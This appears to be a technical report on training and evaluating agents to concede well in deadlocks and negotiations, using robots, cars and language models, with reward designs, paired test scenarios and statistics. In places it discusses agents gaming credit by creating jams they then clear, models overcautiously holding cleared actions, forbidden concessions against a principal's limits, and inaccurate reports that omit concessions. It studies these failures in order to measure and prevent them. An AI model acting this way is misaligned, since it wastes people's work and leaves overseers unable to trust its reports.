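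Crosato, Wei and colleagues added a social term to a driving agent's reward to counter the freezing robot problem. Weighing other people's outcomes should not simply make a car more cautious. A car that stops unnecessarily delays everybody behind it, and a reward that counts their delay encourages it to move.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out, however, that the single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, including themselves. A more serious problem for training is that a driver generally can't observe where another vehicle is trying to go. In a simulator, an agent can learn exactly how much a concession helped, but on the road it has to guess, and it may stop for a driver who was about to park.

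### When everybody wants to yield

If every agent is highly altruistic, they can split into some that always give and others that always take. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, using two five-player games with players drawn from groups of 30 agents. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples, but a patch never regrows once an agent takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river.

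Here the angle was a target for the ratio of the other agents' average reward to the agent's own. The agent expressed this ratio as an angle and lost points in proportion to how far that angle was from the target. The table shows total rewards and a measure of equality, where 1 means that every agent earned the same.

| Group | HarvestPatch total | Equality | Cleanup total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
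| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In the all-altruist groups, most agents did the unselfish work while a few collected nearly all the apples, because someone had to accept the reward that the others were trying to give away. The mixed groups shared the reward more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned far more in total. But mixed groups that averaged 45° or less earned almost nothing in Cleanup, so variety helped only when most agents were already quite unselfish.

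A designer who checks only the total could miss this division. In HarvestPatch, for example, the altruists had the highest total and the lowest equality. The designer can detect the division by counting how often each agent yields. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) addresses the imbalance by adding a preference for fairness to the altruistic reward.

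### Credit for the difference a concession makes

A reward based on the whole group's results is hard to learn from, because it changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. If 100 robots share a building and one backs out of a corridor, the total delay that minute may still rise because a lift breaks down. A difference reward removes these effects by comparing what happened with what would have happened if that one agent had acted differently:

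credit = group's result − group's result if this agent had not conceded

In the ring of five robots, any one can free the rest by reversing for 20 seconds, and each loses 60 seconds if none does. A's credit is the time its action saves the group. If only A reverses, the group loses 20 seconds instead of 300, so A's credit is 280. If B reverses too, the group loses 40 seconds instead of the 20 it would have lost had A stayed put, so A's credit is −20. Reversing therefore earns a large credit when the others need it and a penalty when they don't, which discourages agents from yielding all the time.

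Subtracting the second result makes the effect of A's choice easier to see. It doesn't change which action is best for the group, because the second result doesn't depend on what A actually chose. *PRIMAL*'s blocking test works in a similar way, by removing a robot from the map and measuring how much the others' paths improve.

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) applies the idea to traffic. Ten cars in a simulated road network based on Saint-Arnoult learned which routes to take, and each car's reward counted both its own travel time and the delay it added for others. Average travel time fell for the ten cars and for traffic as a whole, and six of the ten had shorter trips themselves. The experiment covers route choice, so it is only indirect evidence about jams, but it does show that considerate choices can benefit some of the agents that make them.

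To credit a robot for giving way, the designer has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This is difficult in a real corridor, where the designer can't replay the scene with one action changed, as in a simulator. The designer also has to choose which alternative to compare against. Suppose a robot drives into an occupied corridor, creates a jam and then backs out. If the comparison is with staying there, the robot earns credit for saving everybody time and can repeat the process to earn more. It earns nothing if the comparison is with never entering. If the robots' credits keep rising but the total delay does not fall, they may be earning credit for clearing jams they caused.

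### Practising with strangers

An agent that trains only with copies of itself can learn a convention that other agents don't know. Suppose one company's robots learn that when two robots meet in a corridor, the northbound one backs out, while another company's learn that the southbound one does. Each fleet clears every jam among its own robots. But when a northbound robot from the first company meets a southbound one from the second, both reverse, and if their directions are swapped, neither reverses.

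A training method called other-play makes such conventions unreliable during practice. It finds features of the task that can be swapped without changing the task, such as north and south, and swaps them at random for one partner. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy *π* that maximises *J*(*π*, *π*), the expected score when both agents follow *π*. Other-play maximises the average of *J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)), where *φ* is a random swap.

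In the corridor, the software would turn one robot's map upside down in half of the practice meetings. In those meetings both robots' maps show them heading north, so both reverse under the northbound rule, which therefore works only half the time. A rule that the robot nearer its own end backs out works whichever way up the map is. Training therefore favours distance over compass direction, and a robot trained separately in the same way is likely to learn the same rule.

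Other-play has two main limits. First, the designer has to identify the possible swaps, so training can still produce a convention based on a feature the designer overlooked, such as the order in which the robots started up. Second, if the robots meet exactly in the middle, with nothing else to distinguish them, they still need a coin toss.

Designers can also vary the partners an agent trains with. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) says that learning the best response to partners with varied policies is a promising way to prepare agents for strangers. McKee and colleagues also argue for varied groups, but they measured how agents performed in the groups they had trained in, which is weaker evidence of how they would perform with strangers.

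Training on examples of failure can also help. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, collected 3,456 short games in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a car, and each tried to cross first. They trained small networks to imitate the players. The network trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because its training games didn't show anyone recovering from a bad start. A robot trained only on smooth concessions may have the same trouble when both parties have already entered the corridor.

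An agent that has learned to yield can also fail to do so in new surroundings. According to *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, learned driving policies are especially likely to deadlock in layouts unlike those they trained in. A designer therefore has to vary the buildings as well as the partners during training.

### Language models: a rule in the prompt or a trained habit

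A developer can put a rule about conceding in a language model's prompt, as with the odd-even rule for the dining philosophers, or change the model through training. Yang and colleagues' crossing game allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Each player started with 50 points and lost points for changing speed, and the first to cross gained 50. A collision left the driver with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

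The researchers first tested five small language models at 6,924 moments from the recorded games. At each moment, a model took over one player for two seconds. When given only a description of the game, three of the five models raised the risk of collision above the human level without becoming more likely to cross first. Asking them to predict the other player's intentions barely changed their choices.

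Agents yielded too much when a prompt told them to put avoiding collisions first. Llama 4 Maverick slowed down in 57% of cases, compared with 39% without the prompt, and GPT-5.4 Mini sped up in only 11%. In the same cases, people slowed down a third of the time and sped up a third of the time. The prompt made collisions less likely, but it also made the agents less likely to cross first, to below the human level.

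A more detailed prompt gave the models three rules drawn from the human games:

- **Make the outcome predictable.** If it stays uncertain for too long, take a clear action.
- **Complement the other player.** The software estimates both players' social value orientations from their movements. If the two angles add up to well over 90°, both are yielding and the model should go. If they add up to much less, both are pushing and it should slow down.
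- **Recognise who has the advantage.** A player who starts closer or faster should press on. Later in the game, the pedestrian should be readier to yield, because a collision costs the pedestrian more.

Agents need the third rule because two players' angles also add up to 90° when both are at 45°, which leaves it unclear who should go. When Yang and colleagues paired agents with copies of themselves, those without this rule scored lower.

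Language models were too slow to play against people in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash under each prompt. In games with people, the combined score was nearly four times as high with the network based on the three rules as with the one based on the plain description. It was also 43% higher than when two people played each other.

The cautious network also did well. The three rules beat it by only 12%, which implies that the network scored about 28% more than human pairs. A player who yields in this game keeps most of the starting points, while a collision takes 250 from the pair. The human pairs were also easy to outscore, because the researchers paid people by rank, which gave them a reason to compete.

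Yang and colleagues then built the rules into a reward. One agent learned from the game's score alone. Another also lost points for prolonged uncertainty and for angles that did not add up to 90°, and gained points when the pair's prospects improved. During training, the first agent's collision probability settled at about 15% and the second's at about 5%. But the second agent's reward also gave twice as much weight to collision risk, so the social rules may not explain the whole difference.

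In a tournament among programs, the agent trained with the social reward finished just ahead of the network that imitated the prompted model. In this game, then, the content of the rule mattered more than whether it came from a prompt or a reward. But most of the opponents were of types the agent had trained with, so the tournament does not show how it would act with unfamiliar types.

A prompt is easier to read and change than trained behaviour, and a developer can add a rule the day a problem appears. But the rule works only if the model follows it under pressure, and when independently developed agents deadlock, each has a different prompt. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* criticises earlier work for relying on specialised scaffolding that independent developers are unlikely to adopt. Training can make an agent concede habitually without a reminder in every prompt, but the habit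 is harder to inspect and reflects the partners and rewards the developer chose.

### What to reward in a negotiation

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a language model to negotiate by running many practice negotiations, scoring the outcomes, and adjusting the model to make replies like those in the best-scoring runs more likely. The choice of score therefore strongly affects how the model negotiates. A model trained on Wu and colleagues' conflict score could easily learn to be stubborn, because that score can rank a refusal above a nearly ideal deal.

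A reward based on social value orientation has a different problem when one side pays the other. In the stalemate over the delivery slot, the buyer's limit is $60 and the seller's is $40, so any price creates the same total gain of $20. At 45°, the buyer's agent has no reason to prefer $42 to $61. Above 45°, it would rather pay more. Even at 22°, it would rather pay $61 than have no deal, because the seller's $21 gain outweighs its principal's $1 loss. The developer should therefore treat any breach of the principal's limit as a failure, however much it helps the other side.

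The practice partners matter just as much. In the camping task, giving in lost each group 1 point, while a walkout would have lost the model's group 10 and the other group 19. How much risk the model should take depends on whose points the reward counts:

| Points that the reward counts | Holding firm is better if the chance of a walkout is below |
|---|---|
| Its own group's | 10% |
| Both groups' equally | 7% |
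| The other group's | 5% |

Every one of these rewards teaches the model to hold firm if the practice partner never carries out its threat, and to give in if the partner walks out one time in five. Either way, the model learns a fixed response to one kind of partner. To learn when to concede, it needs to be trained with some partners who bluff and some who don't, with evidence in the conversation that helps it tell them apart. If a model trained this way gives in equally often to both kinds, it has learned to react to the threat and ignore the evidence.

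## Testing whether an agent concedes well

A developer who has trained an agent with both bluffing and sincere partners still has to test whether it can tell them apart. Counting how often it gives way won't show this, because an agent that always gives way would get the top score. A useful test includes cases where giving way is wrong, and measures the results for everyone involved.

### Scenarios in pairs

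A tester can write two versions of each scenario that differ by one fact, so that the agent should concede in one and hold its position in the other.

| The agent should give way | The agent should hold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The robot ahead has stood still for a minute and signals that it can't reverse | It has stood still for a minute and signals that it will reverse in five seconds | It is only a delay |
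| The other robot asks the agent to back out with its samples | It asks the agent to leave the samples at an unattended desk | The principal has forbidden the concession |
| A buyer threatens to leave and shows a better offer | The buyer makes the same threat, but has already said that it has no other offer | The buyer is bluffing |

The agent must be able to observe whichever fact changes, or the test measures only luck. "Hold" rules out only the concession in question, so in the second row the agent may still back out with the samples on board.

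*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested whether language models would approve a workplace action or hold it for review, using pairs of similar scenarios with opposite correct answers. In one scenario, an agent was about to send debt notices to 12,400 people although a legal review had found the method unlawful. In the paired scenario, the agent had one notice to send, and three signed checks had cleared it. All 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting correctly held the first action, but 24 wrongly held the second. Overall, the models were right in 98.5% of cases based on real incidents and 63.8% of the reversed cases.

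That gap shrank from about 35 points to about 4 when Serdar and Mertayak used the majority labels of three other raters. The debt-notice pair changed the number of recipients as well as the evidence. In 17 of the 106 scenarios, the test software had added its own risk warning by matching keywords. A tester can avoid such problems by changing only one fact within each pair, checking both halves for accidental clues, and dropping any pair that independent raters label differently.

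An agent should pass a pair only if it gives way in the case where it should and holds firm in the other. If it gives way with probability *p* whatever the evidence, it passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25% and is zero if it always gives way.

### Who else is present

The same agent can do well with one partner and badly with another, so the tester should repeat the scenarios with several kinds.

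| Partner | What the runs can reveal |
|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Jams between agents that make the same choice |
| Strangers | Conventions that only the agent's own kind follows |
| A scripted partner that never yields | Whether the agent gives way when nothing else will work |
| A scripted partner that always yields | Whether the agent goes ahead when it can |
| A scripted exploiter, which pushes in for as long as that works | What habitual yielding loses |
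| People | Whether they understand and trust what the agent does |

Researchers often test agents with strangers through cross-play, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes as pairing agents trained by the same method in separate runs. Ten training runs produce ten agents, which can form ten pairs with their own copies and 45 pairs of strangers. If the agents resolve 95% of deadlocks with copies but 60% with strangers, they have probably learned private conventions. Agents from other makers are a harder test, since cross-play partners still share a training method.

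The number of partners of each kind matters too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that tested each agent as a "resident", in a group made up mostly of its own copies, and as a "visitor" among outsiders. The outsiders included stubborn and altruistic characters, and some who cooperated only if others did. Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. This suggests that the contestants had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios, so a tester should keep some partners and layouts secret until the final test.

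Scripted partners behave consistently, but in a conversation they also have to react to what the agent says. Wu and colleagues had language models label each of the agent's messages, and the label determined the partner's next line. In the conflict tasks, the two main labelling models agreed on only 71% of messages, and a third model settled the disagreements. So testers should read some transcripts to check that the partner responded sensibly.

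*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) offers a practical design for tests with people. Its 119 participants played three four-minute rounds, each with a different agent, and some played in a hallway. The researchers slowed the agents to human speed so that quick reactions alone could not explain a good score. They also asked participants about trust and how smoothly the team worked.

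### Solo runs and baselines

An agent may fail to clear a jam because it can't steer backwards or work out what a deal is worth. Neither shows that it concedes badly, so the tester should run each scenario in stages, as Wu and colleagues did:

1. The agent does the task alone, with all the facts. If it fails, the tester leaves that scenario out of its score.
2. The agent does the task with a partner that behaves well.
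3. The agent meets the difficult partner, in several runs with different random seeds.

Skipping the second stage can make pressure look more harmful than it is. In the conflict tasks, models lost 31 points on average even when the teammate behaved well, compared with 8 points in the other kinds of teamwork.

The first stage leaves weaker agents with fewer and often easier scenarios. Of the 240 tasks, GPT-6 Astra could do 238 alone and gpt-oss-120b only 129. A tester comparing two agents should therefore use only the scenarios that both can do alone.

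The tester should also run an agent that moves at random, to see how many jams clear by chance. In *DPBench*, doubling the number of philosophers cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate, but it also cut the random player's from 13% to 0%, so the larger table was probably an easier test. An agent that always yields and one that always holds are useful baselines for the same reason.

### What to measure

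| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that jam | Runs in which parties still block one another at the time limit, divided by all runs |
| Time to clear | Time from the start of the jam until everyone can move, counting uncleared jams as longer than the limit |
| Total delay | Each party's travel time minus its time when alone, added up over all parties |
| Who bore it | Each party's share of the total delay over many runs |
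| Needless concessions | Runs in which the agent gave way when it should have held |
| Missed concessions | Runs in which the agent held when it should have given way |
| Relapse into livelock | Cleared jams in which the same parties block each other again within two minutes |
| Loss to an exploiter | The agent's average delay when it repeatedly meets an exploiter, minus its delay if they took fair turns |
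| Honesty of the report | Reports that match the log on what the agent gave up, why, and what it left undone |

The median time to clear across all jams is a safer measure than the average across cleared jams. That average leaves out the worst cases, so an agent could improve it by never clearing the hardest jams. The tester should also record whether each jam was a ring of waiting, a livelock or needless waiting.

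### What the robot measures leave out

Chandra and colleagues define six measures for robots that meet in tight spaces. None of them counts jams or measures how long they take to clear.

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in speed | How smoothly a robot moves | A robot that stands still forever gets a nearly perfect score |
| Average delay | Extra time compared with travelling alone | Who bore the delay, and any robot that never arrives |
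| Path deviation | The greatest distance between the actual and ideal paths | Waiting, and reversing along the same path |
| Flow rate | Robots through a gap, per metre of width and second | Who waited, and any result if one robot never gets through |
| Fairness | How close each robot's reward is to its reward under the best joint plan | Whether that plan always sends the same robot back |
| Influence score | How much a robot's presence changes the others' commands | Whether the changes helped or hurt them |

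Path deviation is a particularly poor measure of concessions in a corridor. If a robot reverses 8 metres the way it came, it stays on its original path, so its deviation is zero. Moving half a metre into a passing bay counts as a deviation, though it may take far less time.

A robot that always yields tends to have a low influence score, because it disturbs the others very little. The score also requires running the same encounter without the robot, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real hospital.

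Chandra and colleagues also recommend grouping results by how many robots are interacting. A warehouse may have 500 robots, but if every jam involves only two, a good result is weak evidence of how they would handle jams of five.

### How many runs are enough

When an agent never jams in a test, its true jam rate may still be well above zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual formula for error bars then gives a width of zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning, sets out the Wilson formula. If *p* is the share of *n* runs that jammed, the limits are

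[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With no jams, *p* is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). After 20 clean runs it is 3.84/23.84, or 16%.

| Runs | Upper limit with no jams | Upper limit with one jam |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 24% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| 200 | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| 381 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

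Getting the limit below 1% takes about 380 runs without a jam, or about 560 if one run jams. The tester should choose the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the agent seem better than it is.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs 20 corridor layouts 19 times each, for a total of 380 runs. If each layout either always jams or never does, the 18 extra runs per layout add no information, and the upper limit after a test with no jams is still 16%. Adding layouts is usually more useful than repeating the same ones.

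A tester comparing two agents should start both from the same positions in the same scenarios. Suppose agent B clears 12 jams that agent A doesn't, A clears 3 that B doesn't, and they get the same result in the other 85 scenarios. If the agents were equally good, each of the 15 differing results would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then occur about 3.5% of the time, so B is probably better.

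### Checking the agent's report

Software can check many of the facts in an agent's report against the log, such as how long the agent waited or what price it accepted. It is harder to judge whether the report misleads by leaving something out. A language model can grade hundreds of reports, but it may favour long or confident ones.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that statistical tests on a model's raw grades produce too many false findings. With several common measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the model agreed almost perfectly with human graders, so high agreement can give a tester false confidence.

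People can grade a random sample of the reports and use the results to correct the model's pass rate. Suppose a model passes 90% of 400 reports as honest. In a random sample of 50, the model passes 45 and people pass 40, so the model is too lenient by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80%, with a wider margin of error because the human sample is small. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 human grades.

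### Scores that reward firmness or yielding

In Wu and colleagues' study, the apparent effect of capability depended on the score. More capable models did slightly worse on the conflict score, which favours firmness, though this trend could be chance. They did better when the researchers counted the two sides' combined points.

If a score rewards every concession, an agent can raise it by backing out of corridors that no other robot needs. Testers should instead score the outcome for all parties and report needless and missed concessions separately. They should also count forbidden concessions on their own, so that an agent can't make up for leaving blood samples unattended by saving other robots a few minutes.

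### From simulation to real corridors

Simulators often get the other party's behaviour wrong. Chandra and colleagues note that simulators usually model people with rules that share the work of avoiding collisions, or replay recorded movements. People who follow such rules always help to make room, so an agent could learn to rely on that help. Replayed people never react to the robot, so an agent could learn to expect no help from them. Neither habit would suit an encounter with a real nurse.

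Written tests have a similar gap. The models in Serdar and Mertayak's test read a description and made one decision, so the test doesn't show how an agent behaves over a long job or after somebody refuses its request. A developer should move from simulation to staged encounters in a real building, and then to a small deployment. Real encounters don't come with matching cases for comparison, but reviewers can watch a random sample of stops, including ones that nobody complained about, and judge whether the agent should have given way.

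Incident records can supply cases that a tester wouldn't think of. Wu and colleagues built 94 of their 240 tasks from real records, including 23 from accident reports. The San Francisco power cut could become a scenario in which a taxi approaches a dark signal, gets no reply from its remote worker, and should pull into an empty space before the junction. A twin scenario would be the same except that the only space is in front of a fire station.

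A famous incident may be in a model's training data, so the tester should change the names and details. The tester should also report results on rare cases separately. Suppose an agent jams in 2% of ordinary encounters and 40% of encounters during a power cut. If power cuts account for one encounter in 1,000, the overall rate is only 2.04%, but the extra jams all happen on the same day, when remote workers are least able to help.

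### Reading a sample results table

The results below are invented. Two corridor robots, A and B, each faced 200 pairs of scenarios. In one scenario of each pair, the robot should not have given way. These scenarios were 67 ordinary delays, 67 forbidden concessions and 66 bluffs. Each robot also had 100 encounters with strangers and 100 with copies of itself.

| Measure | A | B | Always yields | Random moves |
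|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed concessions, of 200 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 90 |
| Needless concessions, of 200 | 70 | 16 | 200 | 104 |
| Forbidden concessions, of 67 | 12 | 1 | 67 | 33 |
| Pairs with both halves right, of 200 | 125 | 163 | 0 | 53 |
| Jams with strangers, of 100 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Jams with copies, of 100 | 31 | 7 | 100 | 21 |
| Median time to clear, with strangers | 18 s | 24 s | 16 s | 47 s |
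| Relapses after clearing, with strangers | 9% | 2% | 11% | 26% |
| Average total delay, with strangers | 34 s | 31 s | 33 s | 71 s |
| Agent's share of that delay | 78% | 52% | 97% | 49% |
| Loss to an exploiter, per encounter | 9 s | 2 s | 10 s | 14 s |
| Accurate reports, of 100 | 97 | 84 | – | – |

B got both halves right in 82% of pairs and A in 63%. A missed fewer concessions (first row), and the difference is probably real, since the 95% interval is 2% to 8% for A and 8% to 17% for B. But A missed few largely because it yields so readily. It also gave way in 35% of the cases in which it should have held firm, including 12 in which its principal had forbidden it to.

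The results with strangers don't show which robot jams less. A's interval is 1% to 8% and B's is 3% to 12%, and the robot that always yields did about as well as either. A and B differ clearly when each meets a copy of itself. A jammed in 31 of 100 of these encounters, more often than random moves did, probably because both copies kept backing out. A developer who plans to put 50 of these robots in one hospital should give the results with copies a lot of weight.

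Total delay was similar for both robots, but A bore 78% of it, and an exploiter delayed A nearly as much as it delayed the robot that always yields. A's principal would lose time so that everyone else could pass quickly.

B is the better candidate, but its developer should read its 16 inaccurate reports before releasing the agent. If those reports leave out concessions, the principal can't tell when B has exceeded its authority. B made only one forbidden concession in 67 chances, but the true rate could be as high as 8%.
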